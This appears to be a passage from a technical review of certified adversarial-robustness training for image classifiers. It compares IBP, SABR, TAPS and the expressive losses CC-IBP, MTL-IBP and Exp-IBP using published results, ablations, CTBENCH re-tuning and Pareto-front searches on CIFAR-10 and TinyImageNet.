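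The choice of verifier alone can change which method has the higher certified accuracy. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP's 53.97% comes from CROWN, as Fan and Li point out, whereas CC-IBP's 63.78% comes from branch and bound, so CC-IBP appears to be almost 10 points better. When CC-IBP is verified with CROWN and IBP bounds instead, which take less computation, its certified accuracy is only 52.37%, below the CROWN-IBP figure. CC-IBP still has 8.6 points more standard accuracy, so it is hardly a worse method. But some of its apparent gain in certified accuracy comes from a stronger verifier, and we cannot tell how much without running branch and bound on the CROWN-IBP network.

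The verifier can't explain the improvement over published results on the larger datasets. On TinyImageNet, bounds that take little compute certify 23.58% of the images for CC-IBP, already more than the 22.16% published for STAPS. On downscaled ImageNet, the same bounds certify between 10.64% and 11.42% for the three new losses, compared with the 9.54% published for SortNet.

Training schedules and network sizes also vary. At 8/255, Shi and colleagues trained their IBP network for 160 epochs, 100 fewer than De Palma and colleagues used for MTL-IBP. The extra training may account for some of the 4.4-point gain in standard accuracy. Network width sometimes favours the older method, as with the wide SABR network on MNIST. A published SABR result on TinyImageNet also used a network twice as wide as De Palma and colleagues', but it reached 28.97% standard and 21.36% certified accuracy, far behind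 all three new losses.

### One network per method

Each row of the table describes a single network, but all of these methods can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* argues that a comparison of single networks depends heavily on which trade-off each research group chose. The groups had no agreed rule for this choice. De Palma and colleagues aimed for a high sum of the two accuracies, Mao and colleagues later optimised certified accuracy alone, and most papers did not disclose their criterion.

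At 2/255, Exp-IBP has the highest standard accuracy of the six methods listed, but its certified accuracy is lower than that of every other method except CROWN-IBP. The sum of its two accuracies is 142.26, compared with 142.08 for SABR and 142.74 for STAPS. A slightly larger α might have given a network with lower standard accuracy and higher certified accuracy, but the table includes no such network, so these results don't show that Exp-IBP's geometric mean is a worse formula than the other two averages.

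The case for CC-IBP and MTL-IBP is stronger here because both achieve higher standard and certified accuracy than STAPS. These networks would rank above the STAPS network under any weighting of the two accuracies, but a different STAPS network might have outperformed them.

On downscaled ImageNet, α was kept at or above 0.05 to limit the computation needed for verification, which favours Exp-IBP. All three losses ended up at this limit, and when the bounds are loose, Exp-IBP usually gives the interval bound less influence than CC-IBP and MTL-IBP do at the same α. Exp-IBP could therefore get closer to adversarial training within the permitted range.

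Exp-IBP's lead over MTL-IBP, 2.6 points of standard accuracy and 1.2 points of certified accuracy, might disappear if MTL-IBP could use a smaller α. The trained networks fit this explanation. IBP alone certified 0.19% of the images for Exp-IBP, 0.92% for CC-IBP and 1.41% for MTL-IBP, so the Exp-IBP network has the loosest interval bounds. On TinyImageNet, where De Palma and colleagues used smaller values of α, the three losses are within 0.3 points of one another in certified accuracy.

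### Test-set tuning and random variation

De Palma and colleagues tuned their losses on the same images they used for the final results. This was common practice at the time, and many of the borrowed figures probably have the same flaw. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* calls the practice "clearly problematic", although its main experiments follow it to stay comparable with earlier work. Each setting's score depends partly on luck, so choosing the setting with the best score also selects for good luck. A group that tries more settings gets a larger boost from this, so the comparison may still be unfair even if everyone tunes on the test set.

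Random variation between training runs seems to be small. De Palma and colleagues repeated the CC-IBP and MTL-IBP runs at 8/255 three more times:

| Loss | Standard accuracy, mean (%) | Standard deviation | Certified accuracy, mean (%) | Standard deviation | Certified accuracy, range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 54.04 | 0.23 | 35.06 | 0.29 | 34.73–35.34 |
| MTL-IBP | 53.77 | 0.40 | 35.25 | 0.18 | 35.05–35.44 |

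The main comparison uses MTL-IBP's highest certified accuracy from any run, 35.44%. Using the mean instead reduces its lead over SABR in certified accuracy from 0.31 points to 0.12, which is less than one standard deviation. Its lead in standard accuracy grows from 1.0 to 1.4 points, because the run with the highest certified accuracy also had the lowest standard accuracy. At this radius, the evidence therefore supports an advantage over the published SABR network only in standard accuracy.

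The repeated runs cover only one benchmark. If the spread is similar at 2/255, CC-IBP's lead of 0.8 points over STAPS in certified accuracy is larger than the noise from training, but MTL-IBP's lead of 0.3 points is not. The finite test set adds further uncertainty, since a certified accuracy near 63% on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.5 points. The error of the difference between two networks may be smaller, because both are tested on the same images and probably fail on many of the same ones. On TinyImageNet, the gaps in certified accuracy exceed four points, which is much too large for training noise or the choice of test images to explain.

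## Controlled experiments on the coefficient, the attack and the choice of loss

Published figures are hard to compare, so De Palma and colleagues also ran experiments within a single training pipeline, changing the coefficient, the attack, the rule for choosing α, or the formula. The developers of SABR and TAPS had already run similar experiments on their own methods, and some of those results are relevant to the same question.

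### Varying the coefficient

For each of their three losses, De Palma and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with different values of α. On the first 1,000 test images, they measured standard accuracy, accuracy under attack, and certified accuracy with three verifiers. The weakest verifier was IBP, the next used the better of the CROWN and IBP bounds, and the strongest was branch and bound.

Standard accuracy fell steadily as α grew. The share of images that IBP alone could certify generally rose, as it should when the interval bounds get more weight. Certified accuracy with branch and bound was less regular, and in some settings it rose with α and then fell. This rise and fall is expected because a very small α leaves the bounds so loose that the verifier runs out of time before it finishes the proof. Increasing α makes proofs easier, but the network also misclassifies more images, and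 those cannot be certified.

At 2/255, the best trade-offs lay around α = 0.01 for CC-IBP and between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, whose standard accuracy dropped more sharply as α grew. Exp-IBP needs a larger α because it gives the IBP gradient little weight while the bounds are loose. It was extremely sensitive to α, with good results only very close to 0.1. This may be because tighter bounds increase the weight on the IBP gradient, which tightens the bounds further, so a small increase in α could move a network from loose bounds to tight ones. This explanation is a guess based on the formula, not a measured effect.

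At 8/255, the best values of α were near 0.5 for all three losses. The share certified by IBP generally kept rising with α, but at this radius it did not for MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP. Past some point, the extra weight on the bound probably reduced the number of correct predictions by more than it increased the number of proofs.

*Certified Training* had found a similar rise and fall in certified accuracy for SABR, whose coefficient λ is the size of the small box. Müller and colleagues varied λ from 0.0125 to 1 and compared three verifiers. At λ = 1, which is IBP training, the choice of verifier made little difference. As the boxes shrank, the share of images that IBP could certify dropped quickly, even though training still used IBP bounds. The share certified with linear relaxations fell later, but never rose as the networks became more accurate. Only the share certified with branch and bound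 rose at first, and then it fell too. The pattern was stronger in narrower networks, which are easier to over-regularise. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) also varied λ for SABR, and found that both standard and certified accuracy improved as λ fell to about 0.4.

The best coefficient therefore depends on the verifier. If IBP were the only verifier, a large α would give the best certified accuracy at 2/255, and there would be much less reason to use an intermediate value. Small values of α work well because branch and bound can prove robustness for networks that IBP cannot verify at all.

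Müller and colleagues also looked at why standard accuracy improves as the boxes shrink. They measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical, between the gradient of the training loss and that of the ordinary loss. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the similarity was 0.56 for a network trained with IBP and 0.81 for one trained with SABR at λ = 0.05. A step that reduces the SABR loss is thus more likely than one that reduces the IBP loss to help on unperturbed images as well.

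These sweeps support part of the hypothesis. On the same dataset and architecture, the best α for MTL-IBP is at least 50 times larger at 8/255 than at 2/255, so no fixed ratio could suit both radii.

The experiments provide less evidence on whether a loss has to reach both ends of the range. No tuned α in De Palma and colleagues' main experiments exceeds 0.5, so a family of losses limited to α between 0 and 0.5 would have produced the same networks. The lower end matters more, since the tuned α for MTL-IBP at 2/255 is 0.004, which gives the IBP loss less than half a percent of the total weight.

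### Removing or weakening the attack

If the lower end of the interpolation matters, using the adversarial loss there should matter too. De Palma and colleagues tested this with CC-IBP by replacing the attacked image with the original. The loss then averages the ordinary margins with the IBP margins, so its lower end is the ordinary loss.

Removing the attack cut certified accuracy from 63.78% to 38.80% at 2/255, despite a larger α, but only from 35.27% to 33.21% at 8/255. The weights in CC-IBP account for much of this difference. At α = 0.01, the attacked margin gets 99% of the weight and the IBP margin gets 1%. Without the attack, that 99% would go to the ordinary margin, and training would be close to ordinary training. At α = 0.5 the two weights are equal, so half the weight would still be on the IBP margin.

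The 25-point drop at 2/255 probably overstates what the attack contributes, because it depends on where De Palma and colleagues stopped raising α. Without an attack, the loss still becomes the IBP loss at α = 1, and the plain IBP network in *CTBENCH* reached 55.99% certified accuracy at this radius. Raising α further should therefore have increased certified accuracy above 38.80%, with some loss of standard accuracy. The attack clearly helps, but the fairer comparison may be with that IBP network, which CC-IBP beats by 7.8 points of certified accuracy and 12.6 points of standard accuracy.

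*Certified Training* contains a similar ablation for SABR. Müller and colleagues fixed λ at 0.05 and changed only how they chose the centre of the small box. The results are for the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255:

| Centre of the small box | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | 80.4 | 61.0 |
| FGSM attack | 80.8 | 58.2 |
| Random point | 84.1 | 28.3 |
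| Original image | 82.5 | 27.4 |

Moving the box to a random centre gave almost as low a certified accuracy as not moving it, so the box has to move towards inputs with a high loss. But Müller and colleagues did not re-tune λ, which sets the box size, for the versions without an attack. A larger box would have recovered some of the lost certified accuracy, as a larger α would for CC-IBP.

Using an attack matters much more than how strong it is. De Palma and colleagues found little difference between single-step and multi-step attacks for CC-IBP. For SABR, certified accuracy was 2.8 points lower with FGSM than with PGD. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023), which introduced TAPS, varied the number of attack steps on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Going from one step to 100 raised certified accuracy from 93.36% to 93.46% and lowered standard accuracy from 98.22%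 to 97.94%. Even with one step, TAPS certified more images than plain IBP, which certified 93.15%.

Adversarial training with single-step attacks can produce networks that resist only single-step attacks, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. This would lower certified accuracy, because an image that a stronger attack can defeat cannot be certified. The similar results for weak and strong attacks suggest that catastrophic overfitting did not occur in these runs.

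### Closeness to the worst-case loss

A competing explanation for these results, instead of expressivity, is that a training loss works well because it is close to the true worst-case loss, and the coefficient only helps researchers get closer. Mao and colleagues stated this view most clearly, writing that the core challenge is to find precise estimates of the worst-case loss, with a small average error and low variance, that are also easy to optimise.

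Their evidence came from small networks, for which mixed-integer programming can find the exact worst case. On a convolutional network, SABR's average error was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS reduced it by another factor of five. Certified accuracy was lowest with IBP and highest with TAPS. They also compared several estimates on a single TAPS-trained network over the whole MNIST test set, and the TAPS estimate again had the smallest error and variance. *Certified Training* had reported a similar test on 100 MNIST images. SABR's estimates often fell below the true worst case, but they were generally closer to it than the IBP bounds or a strong PGD attack.

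The three methods differ in more than precision, which weakens this evidence. Moving from IBP to SABR and then to TAPS also reduces the influence of the interval bounds on training. Either change could explain the better networks, and comparing the three methods cannot show how much each contributes.

De Palma and colleagues varied α while keeping the loss formula fixed. They trained with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR on the first 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images and kept the last 20% for validation. For each loss, they tried α = 0.001, 0.003, 0.007, 0.01 and 0.03 at perturbation radius 2/255, and 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 at 8/255.

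CNN7 is too large for the worst-case loss to be computed exactly, so De Palma and colleagues estimated it with branch and bound. The verifier spent 15 seconds tightening the lower bound on each margin, even if it proved the margin positive sooner. Putting these bounds into cross-entropy gives the branch-and-bound loss. With nine margins per CIFAR-10 image, 100 images take up to 3 hours and 45 minutes if the verifier handles the margins one at a time. They had 30 networks to measure, which is presumably why they used only 100 validation images for this part.

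They measured how close the training loss was to the branch-and-bound loss by averaging the training loss minus the branch-and-bound loss, and by taking the root mean square of the same difference, which also counts errors that cancel in the average. If the training loss is too high by 1 on one image and too low by 1 on another, the average error is 0 but the root mean square is 1. They judged the networks themselves by the sum of the ordinary loss and the branch-and-bound loss, with lower sums being better.

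The training loss closest to the branch-and-bound loss did not necessarily give the best network. The best networks had a training loss above the branch-and-bound loss at 2/255 and below it at 8/255. For CC-IBP at 2/255, choosing α to bring the two losses closest together gave 81.93% standard and 61.12% certified accuracy. Choosing α by the sum of losses gave 79.95% and 63.70%.

The network chosen by closeness had 2.6 points less certified accuracy than the other network and 2.0 points more standard accuracy. Its two accuracies add up to 143.05, compared with 143.65 for the other network and 142.74 for the published STAPS network. Closeness was therefore a reasonable way to choose α here, although it did not give the highest certified accuracy. These results support De Palma and colleagues' conclusion that better approximations do not necessarily lead to better performance, but not the stronger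 claim that closeness is irrelevant.

The experiment has several limits:

- A hundred images is a small sample. An accuracy near 60% measured on 100 images would have a standard error of about 5 points. The error in an average loss depends on how much the loss varies between images, and a few images with very loose bounds can dominate it.
- Five values of α locate the best one only roughly. At 2/255, neighbouring values differ by a factor of up to three.
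- The branch-and-bound loss is itself an upper bound. The verifier may stop before its margins are tight, and combining separate minima in cross-entropy adds slack of its own.

The last of these affects the two radii differently. At 2/255, the training loss of the best networks is above the branch-and-bound loss, which is at least as high as the true worst-case loss. These networks therefore trained on overestimates, at least on average over the sample. At 8/255, the training loss is below an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, so it may or may not be an overestimate. Only the result at 2/255 counts against the rival explanation, and De Palma and colleagues base their conclusion on it.

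Some of the overestimate at 2/255 probably comes from the enlarged attack radius of 4.2/255, which raises the adversarial part of the loss above any value it could reach in the smaller box used for verification. This complicates the role of α but doesn't support the closeness explanation. Training on a larger box than necessary makes the loss a worse estimate by design, yet De Palma and colleagues got their best results that way.

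De Palma and colleagues chose α for the 79.95/63.70 network on held-out images, whereas they had tuned their main CC-IBP network on the test set. The main network reached 80.09% and 63.78%, so choosing α on the test set seems to have inflated the results very little. The other settings may still have benefited from earlier tuning on test images.

### Why a good estimate can be a poor objective

The idea that a training loss should be a good estimate of the worst-case loss also has problems that don't depend on any experiment. Adding 5 to a loss makes it a poor estimate but leaves every gradient, and therefore training, unchanged. The estimate can also be exact when the network is useless. If a network gives all ten classes the same score for every input, all its margins are 0, its interval bounds are exact, and both the adversarial loss and the IBP loss are ln 10, or about 2.30. Every expressive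 loss then equals the worst-case loss at every α.

Loss values can be a poor guide to how a training choice affects certified accuracy. Müller and colleagues compared the IBP loss of trained networks on small boxes around attacked points with the loss on boxes around the original images. The loss was higher around the attacked points, but the difference was small compared with the differences between training methods or between verifiers. Yet in their ablation, training on boxes around the original images cut certified accuracy by more than half. The networks in the loss comparison had already been trained for robustness, which may have made the two losses closer than they were early in training.

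A more basic objection is that the worst-case loss measures whether a network is robust, while certified accuracy also requires that a verifier can prove it. Even a perfect estimate of the worst-case loss would not directly make the proof easier.

An ablation by Mao and colleagues shows how much this matters. They knew that robust networks can be hard to certify, so they did not train on the TAPS loss alone. Their objective was the TAPS loss multiplied by the IBP loss, with a weight $w$ on the TAPS gradient relative to the IBP gradient. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, they varied this weight:

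| Training | Standard accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Average verification time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP loss alone | 97.6 | 93.37 | 93.15 | 2.3 |
| $w$ = 1 | 97.86 | 93.80 | 93.36 | 4.5 |
| $w$ = 5 | 97.94 | 94.01 | 93.62 | 6.9 |
| $w$ = 10 | 98.25 | 94.43 | 93.02 | 15.7 |
| $w$ = 20 | 98.75 | 94.33 | 82.67 | 73.7 |
| TAPS loss alone | 98.5 | 94.50 | 17.50 | 817.1 |

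The verifier finished only part of the test set in two days for $w$ = 20 and for the TAPS loss alone, so those figures are less certain. Still, the network trained on the TAPS loss alone resisted attacks on 94.5% of the images, while the verifier could prove robustness on only 17.5%. TAPS was the most precise estimate in the tests, but it gave good certified accuracy only when combined with the much less precise IBP loss.

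The combination is also close to an expressive loss. If $T$ is the TAPS loss and $U$ the IBP loss, the weighted gradient is

$$2\beta\,U\,\nabla T + 2(1-\beta)\,T\,\nabla U = 2\,T\,U\left(\beta\,\frac{\nabla T}{T} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{\nabla U}{U}\right), \qquad w = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

The bracket is the gradient of $\beta \ln T + (1-\beta)\ln U$, the logarithm of a weighted geometric mean. Mao and colleagues therefore used the same gradient direction as Exp-IBP would, but with the TAPS loss in place of the adversarial loss and with both losses averaged over a batch. Their best weight, $w = 5$, corresponds to an Exp-IBP coefficient of 1/6. Certified accuracy rose and then fell as $w$ increased, the same pattern seen with α and with SABR's box size.

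These results suggest that the interval bound may help mainly by penalising networks that are hard to verify, and only secondarily by correcting an attack's underestimate of the worst-case loss. That would explain why overestimating the worst-case loss worked better at 2/255, since the IBP part of the loss is largest for images with loose bounds, where proofs tend to be hardest. It doesn't explain the pattern at 8/255 as easily, but the comparison with the true worst-case loss is uncertain there.

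### SABR with the same tuning

SABR has a more elaborate justification than the three averages, so comparing it with them is a good test of whether the formula matters. If SABR's small boxes capture the worst input in a way that simple averaging doesn't, it should do better than the averages when all are tuned equally.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues chose α for SABR the same way as for CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, by the sum of losses on the validation images. SABR reached 79.69% standard and 63.33% certified accuracy, slightly better than the 79.24% and 62.84% originally published but no better than CC-IBP, which reached 79.95% and 63.70%. The 0.37-point gap in certified accuracy is smaller than the standard error of about 0.5 points.

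This is also the run whose enlarged radius of 4.2/255 counts against the original explanation of SABR. Its small boxes could lie entirely outside the region that the verifier checks, which extends only to 2/255. Even at the largest α in the search, 0.03, a small box covers changes from about 3.95/255 to 4.2/255 in any coordinate that the attack moves to the edge of the larger box. Overlap in that coordinate would require an α of at least 0.26. One such coordinate is enough to put the whole small box outside the region, and attacks that follow gradient signs usually push many coordinates to the edge.

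The experiment does not rule out the original explanation, that the small box approximates the worst case over the larger region. Robustness over the larger region does imply robustness over the smaller one, which the verifier checks. But under this explanation, the training loss is a deliberate overestimate for the smaller region.

The result on TinyImageNet is more striking:

| Loss on TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
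|---|---|---|
| SABR, as published | 28.85 | 20.46 |
| SABR, tuned by De Palma and colleagues | 38.68 | 25.85 |
| CC-IBP | 38.61 | 26.39 |
| MTL-IBP | 37.56 | 26.09 |
| Exp-IBP | 38.71 | 26.18 |

De Palma and colleagues re-tuned SABR, using α = 0.01 instead of the original 0.4 and more regularisation. Standard accuracy rose by 9.8 points and certified accuracy by 5.4. The four tuned losses differ by at most 0.54 points in certified accuracy, a tenth of the gain from re-tuning SABR. The pattern was similar on downscaled ImageNet, where a tuned SABR also performed about as well as the three averages.

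It isn't clear how much of the gain came from α and how much from regularisation or other differences in the pipeline. But the original network does look over-regularised. Müller and colleagues report that branch and bound took about 2 hours to verify it, compared with 28 hours for CIFAR-10. The verifier could probably have handled a network with much looser bounds, which smaller boxes would have produced. Training time may be one reason they didn't find a better value. One training run on TinyImageNet took more than 57 hours on their graphics card, so even a short search would have taken weeks on a single card.

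In one respect, the new value of α supports the original account, in which small boxes help by regularising the network less, because the best box is 40 times smaller than the one Müller and colleagues chose. But a box this small covers only 1% of the allowed range in each coordinate, so it contains the worst input only if the attack has already found a point extremely close to it. At α = 0.01, SABR is better described as adversarial training with a small penalty for loose bounds, which is also a fair description of CC-IBP and MTL-IBP at the same value.

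### The missing control

The experiments, which cover four losses and a few image benchmarks, give good evidence that several different formulas perform about equally well once tuned. SABR is the most convincing case because it works differently from the averages.

The other part of the hypothesis, that a loss needs the range to do well, has weaker support. Testing it requires a loss that lacks the range but is tuned as much as the losses that have it, in the same pipeline. CC-IBP without an attack comes closest, because it keeps the bound, the averaging and the training recipe and replaces only the lower end. But De Palma and colleagues report it as an ablation with a raised α. A proper control would vary α over the whole interval, retune the regularisation, and compare the trade-offs with those of ordinary CC-IBP.

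TAPS offers some indirect evidence on whether the coefficient has to be continuous. Its balance depends on how many of the later layers PGD handles instead of IBP, so it can change only one whole layer at a time. Mao and colleagues tried giving PGD between zero and six ReLU layers on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, giving PGD more layers raised standard accuracy, and certified accuracy with branch and bound kept rising until PGD handled most of the network. At 8/255, all accuracies rose at first, then dropped suddenly and recovered slowly, and certified accuracy never returned to its level with one layer. A coefficient that moves in such large steps may skip over good settings. However, Mao and colleagues suspected that accuracy dropped because the added IBP loss dominated a harder optimisation problem, in which case finer steps would not have prevented the drop.

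Poor tuning may also have lowered the published figures for methods without an expressive loss, as it seems to have done for SABR on TinyImageNet. Other researchers later did their own tuning of several of those methods.

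## Independent re-tuning of the competing methods

Nobody had yet tuned a method without an expressive loss as thoroughly as the expressive ones in the same code, but two later studies came close. Mao and colleagues retrained the main methods for CTBENCH in 2025. In June 2026, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos went further in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* and searched for each method's whole range of trade-offs. Neither group had worked on the expressive-loss paper, and Mao had helped develop a competing method, TAPS.

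### CTBENCH: shared code and a grid search

Mao and colleagues first corrected two faults they had found in published code for batch normalisation. Some programs saved memory by processing a batch in parts and adding up the gradients, but they normalised each part with its own statistics. Others ran the attack with long-run averages and computed the ordinary loss with the current batch's statistics, so the network effectively changed within a single training step. CTBENCH sets the statistics once per batch and uses them throughout.

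The second correction made it possible to mix the ordinary loss into any method:

$$L = (1-w)\,L_{\text{ordinary}} + w\,L_{\text{method}} + \text{regularisation}.$$

Mao and colleagues tried values of $w$ between 0.7 and 1. They also increased the ℓ1 penalty until accuracy was roughly the same on the training and evaluation images. For MTL-IBP, they tried three values of α per benchmark: 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 at small radii, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at large ones. For SABR, they mostly kept the published box size.

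For verification, they used fast bounds and then MN-BaB, the branch-and-bound verifier of Ferrari and colleagues, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. They also compared MN-BaB with OVAL, the verifier that De Palma and colleagues use. The two gave different results on only 15 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255, so the choice of verifier explains very little of the difference between the two groups' results.

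Each cell below gives standard accuracy and then certified accuracy, except in the last column, which gives the mean and standard deviation of certified accuracy over three runs.

| Setting | Method | Published (%) | CTBENCH (%) | Certified, three runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 55.32 ± 0.68 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 56.69 ± 0.58 |
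| | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 63.62 ± 0.22 |
| | STAPS | 79.76 / 62.98 | 77.05 / 64.21 | 63.96 ± 0.27 |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 64.00 ± 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94 / 34.97 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 34.99 ± 0.28 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 46.29 / 33.38 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 32.49 ± 0.18 |
| | SABR | 52.38 / 35.13 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 34.97 ± 0.62 |
| | STAPS | 52.82 / 34.65 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 35.32 ± 0.25 |
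| | MTL-IBP | 53.35 / 35.44 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.23 ± 0.18 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92 / 17.87 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 19.87 ± 0.19 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 25.62 / 17.93 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 21.69 ± 0.42 |
| | SABR | 28.85 / 20.46 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 21.14 ± 0.20 |
| | STAPS | 28.98 / 22.16 | 30.63 / 22.31 | 22.03 ± 0.25 |
| | MTL-IBP | 37.56 / 26.09 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 27.49 ± 0.21 |

Most certified accuracies rose, but at 2/255 the gains for CROWN-IBP, SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP came with lower standard accuracy, because Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy.

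At 2/255, the three-run means of certified accuracy for SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP are within 0.4 points of one another. MTL-IBP has the best standard accuracy, by one to two points. STAPS does not fit the hypothesis neatly, because it certifies as many images as MTL-IBP even though no single coefficient takes it all the way to the IBP loss.

MTL-IBP's lead over plain IBP depends strongly on the radius. After re-tuning, MTL-IBP certifies 8.4 points more than IBP at 2/255, but only 0.1 points more at 8/255, where the published lead was 0.5. Its remaining advantage at 8/255 is in standard accuracy, where it is almost six points ahead. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best recent method's lead over IBP fell from 0.52 points to 0.15 after re-tuning.

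Mao and colleagues argue that nobody can fully separate the effects of their corrected code and their tuning, because the corrections allowed them to tune $w$. But in the one example they give, IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3, nearly all of the gain came from tuning. The published settings gave 93.10% certified accuracy in the original code and 93.18% in CTBENCH, and tuning raised this to 93.80%.

The choice of code made a larger difference on a five-layer network. With the same settings in both programs, IBP certified 92.88% of images in CTBENCH and 81.81% in the code of De Palma and colleagues. For MTL-IBP, the gap was only one point. But the settings were tuned in CTBENCH on the larger CNN7 network, so they may suit CTBENCH better.

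The best settings also complicate the role of expressivity. Mao and colleagues were surprised to find that adding some of the ordinary loss could improve both standard and certified accuracy by a large margin at small radii. Their MTL-IBP network for TinyImageNet used $w = 0.7$ and α = 0.05, which gives weights of 0.3 to the ordinary loss, 0.665 to the adversarial loss and 0.035 to the IBP loss. This kind of loss is not strictly expressive, because it still includes some of the ordinary loss at α = 0.

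### Searching for whole Pareto fronts

CTBENCH still reports one network per method. Kaulen and colleagues instead looked for each method's Pareto front of standard and certified accuracy. They used the same procedure for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP:

1. Train networks with ten random combinations of settings, and measure standard accuracy and certified accuracy with fast, incomplete verifiers.
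2. Fit a statistical model that predicts both accuracies for untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Train the next network with the settings that promise the largest expected improvement to the front. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 100 networks.
4. Run the whole search three times with different random seeds, for a total of 300 networks per method and benchmark.
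5. Verify the networks on the resulting front with αβ-CROWN, a leading branch-and-bound verifier, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. If the front has more than five networks, group those with nearly identical results and verify one from each group.

The improvement in step 3 is the area a network adds. A network with 80% standard and 60% certified accuracy covers every pair of accuracies up to those values, an area of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A second network with 70% and 64% adds 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.028, because only the strip above 60% certified accuracy is new. Progress anywhere along the front increases the total area, so there is no need to decide in advance how much standard accuracy a point of certified accuracy is worth.

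For MTL-IBP, the search varied 14 settings together, including α, the learning rate, the optimiser, the length of each training phase, and the radii for the attack and the bound. It did not start from any published settings. On one graphics card, the search at 2/255 took 237 hours and verifying the front took another 1,315 hours.

Kaulen and colleagues also retrained networks with published settings in their own code, to check that the code was not responsible for their gains. Most results were close to the published ones. An exception was MTL-IBP at 8/255, where certified accuracy with a fast verifier was 32.33%, compared with the published 34.64%, so their code did not give MTL-IBP an advantage.

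A weakness of the procedure is that results from the fast verifiers determine which networks reach step 5. Among the MTL-IBP networks on the front, the correlation between ranking by fast verification and ranking by branch and bound was 0.98 at 8/255 but only 0.33 at 2/255. For CTBENCH's MTL-IBP network at 2/255, IBP and CROWN-IBP bounds certified 23.31% of the images, while branch and bound certified 64.41%. The search may therefore have missed good networks at small radii, especially for SABR and MTL-IBP, whose bounds are loose.

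The table shows the two ends of each front, again with standard accuracy first.

| Setting | Method | Highest standard accuracy (%) | Highest certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 79.90 / 64.49 |
| | MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.10 / 64.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.20 / 28.33 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
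| | CROWN-IBP | 61.43 / 28.72 | 49.73 / 34.78 |
| | SABR | 59.12 / 28.68 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.82 / 32.55 | 51.87 / 35.74 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.24 / 20.79 | 31.92 / 21.82 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.38 / 20.71 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 42.27 / 23.13 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.80 / 30.45 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

### Small radii: the expressive losses stay ahead

Only SABR and MTL-IBP networks remain when all four fronts at 2/255 are merged, and the same is true on TinyImageNet. SABR tends to do better at high standard accuracy, with 81.96% standard and 64.11% certified accuracy at 2/255, while MTL-IBP reaches slightly higher certified accuracy, with 79.87% standard and 64.54% certified. But another SABR network practically matches that result, with 79.90% and 64.49%. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 points as noise because that was the largest standard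 deviation they saw between repeated runs.

These results come close to the control experiment that was missing before. IBP and CROWN-IBP had the same number of trials, and the search could also tune κ, the weight of the ordinary loss, for both. Each method therefore had an adjustable range, but it started from the ordinary loss instead of the adversarial loss. The best IBP network's certified accuracy is 8.6 points lower than that of the best MTL-IBP network at 2/255, and 8.9 points lower on TinyImageNet. At small radii, an adjustable range is thus not enough to match MTL-IBP, and including the attack makes a large difference.

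CROWN-IBP improved a lot with better tuning and complete verification. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the new search found a network with 76.33% standard accuracy and 60.94% certified accuracy, which is less than four points of certified accuracy below the best MTL-IBP network. The published gap to CC-IBP was about ten points, so tuning and verification account for well over half of it, but not all.

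The upper end of the range seems to matter less than the lower end. De Palma, the lead author of the expressive-loss paper, repeated several methods in a single pipeline in 2026. One of them was IBP-R, which adds a penalty on loose neurons to adversarial training and never becomes the IBP loss. The figures are means with 95% confidence intervals, over six runs for CC-IBP and four for the others:

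| Setting | Method | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83 ± 0.29 | 63.51 ± 0.25 |
| | MTL-IBP | 79.87 ± 0.31 | 63.21 ± 0.13 |
| | SABR | 79.38 ± 0.28 | 63.54 ± 0.46 |
| | IBP-R | 79.55 ± 0.20 | 60.84 ± 0.70 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.31 ± 0.40 | 26.45 ± 0.24 |
| | MTL-IBP | 41.20 ± 0.39 | 26.37 ± 0.18 |
| | SABR | 41.13 ± 0.37 | 26.46 ± 0.85 |
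| | IBP-R | 41.10 ± 0.76 | 25.95 ± 0.66 |

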